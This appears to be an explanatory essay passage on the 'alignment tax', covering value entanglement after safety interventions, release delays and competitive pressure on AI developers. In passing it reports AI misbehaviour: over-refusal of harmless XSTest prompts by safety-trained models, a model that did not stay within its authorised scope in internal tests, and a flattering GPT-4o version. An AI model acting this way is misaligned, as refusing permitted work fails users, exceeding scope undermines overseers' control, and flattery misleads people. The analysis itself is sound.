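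Strengthening one value in a model can unintentionally change others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) had models rate actions in everyday scenarios before and after an intervention, such as one meant to make them place more weight on security or less on power. They grouped the ratings into ten broad human values and measured how closely changes in one value tracked changes in another across scenarios. The links were often strongest for conformity, tradition and security.

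They call this entanglement a tax because it makes an intervention less precise, but their measure counts helpful and harmful shifts equally. The effects also look small, with typical scores of 0.10 to 0.15. By the paper's formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.03 to 0.05 between two values. The study covered prompting, SFT and DPO, but not RL. In the reported runs aimed at reducing the importance of power, DPO moved that value by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, while SFT barely moved it. Those runs therefore can't show which method has fewer side effects for the same gain.

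### Delay and competition

Leike counts the time before release as a separate alignment tax. Safety training itself can be quick. Each Safety Tax run on s1.1 took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, but testing a model and fixing the problems found can take far longer. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A postponed model earns nothing from the public and gives competitors time to catch up, and benchmarks don't measure either effect.

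The measured drawbacks of safety training give some support to the worry that developers facing competition will be tempted to skimp on safety. For example, some of the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter models refused at least 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

The opposing view is that customers pay for reliable behaviour, so much of what developers spend on alignment improves the product. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though InstructGPT had lower benchmark scores, and safe completions made OpenAI's models safer and more helpful. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its authorised scope, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public.

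That argument works best for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so demand doesn't always favour the more reliable model. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the people it protects are usually not the ones paying for it. A company that skipped this part of safety training could please its customers with fewer refusals while other people bore the risk. Competition gives developers a reason to build agents that follow instructions, but protections that mainly benefit outsiders are more likely to need the coordination that Christiano proposed.
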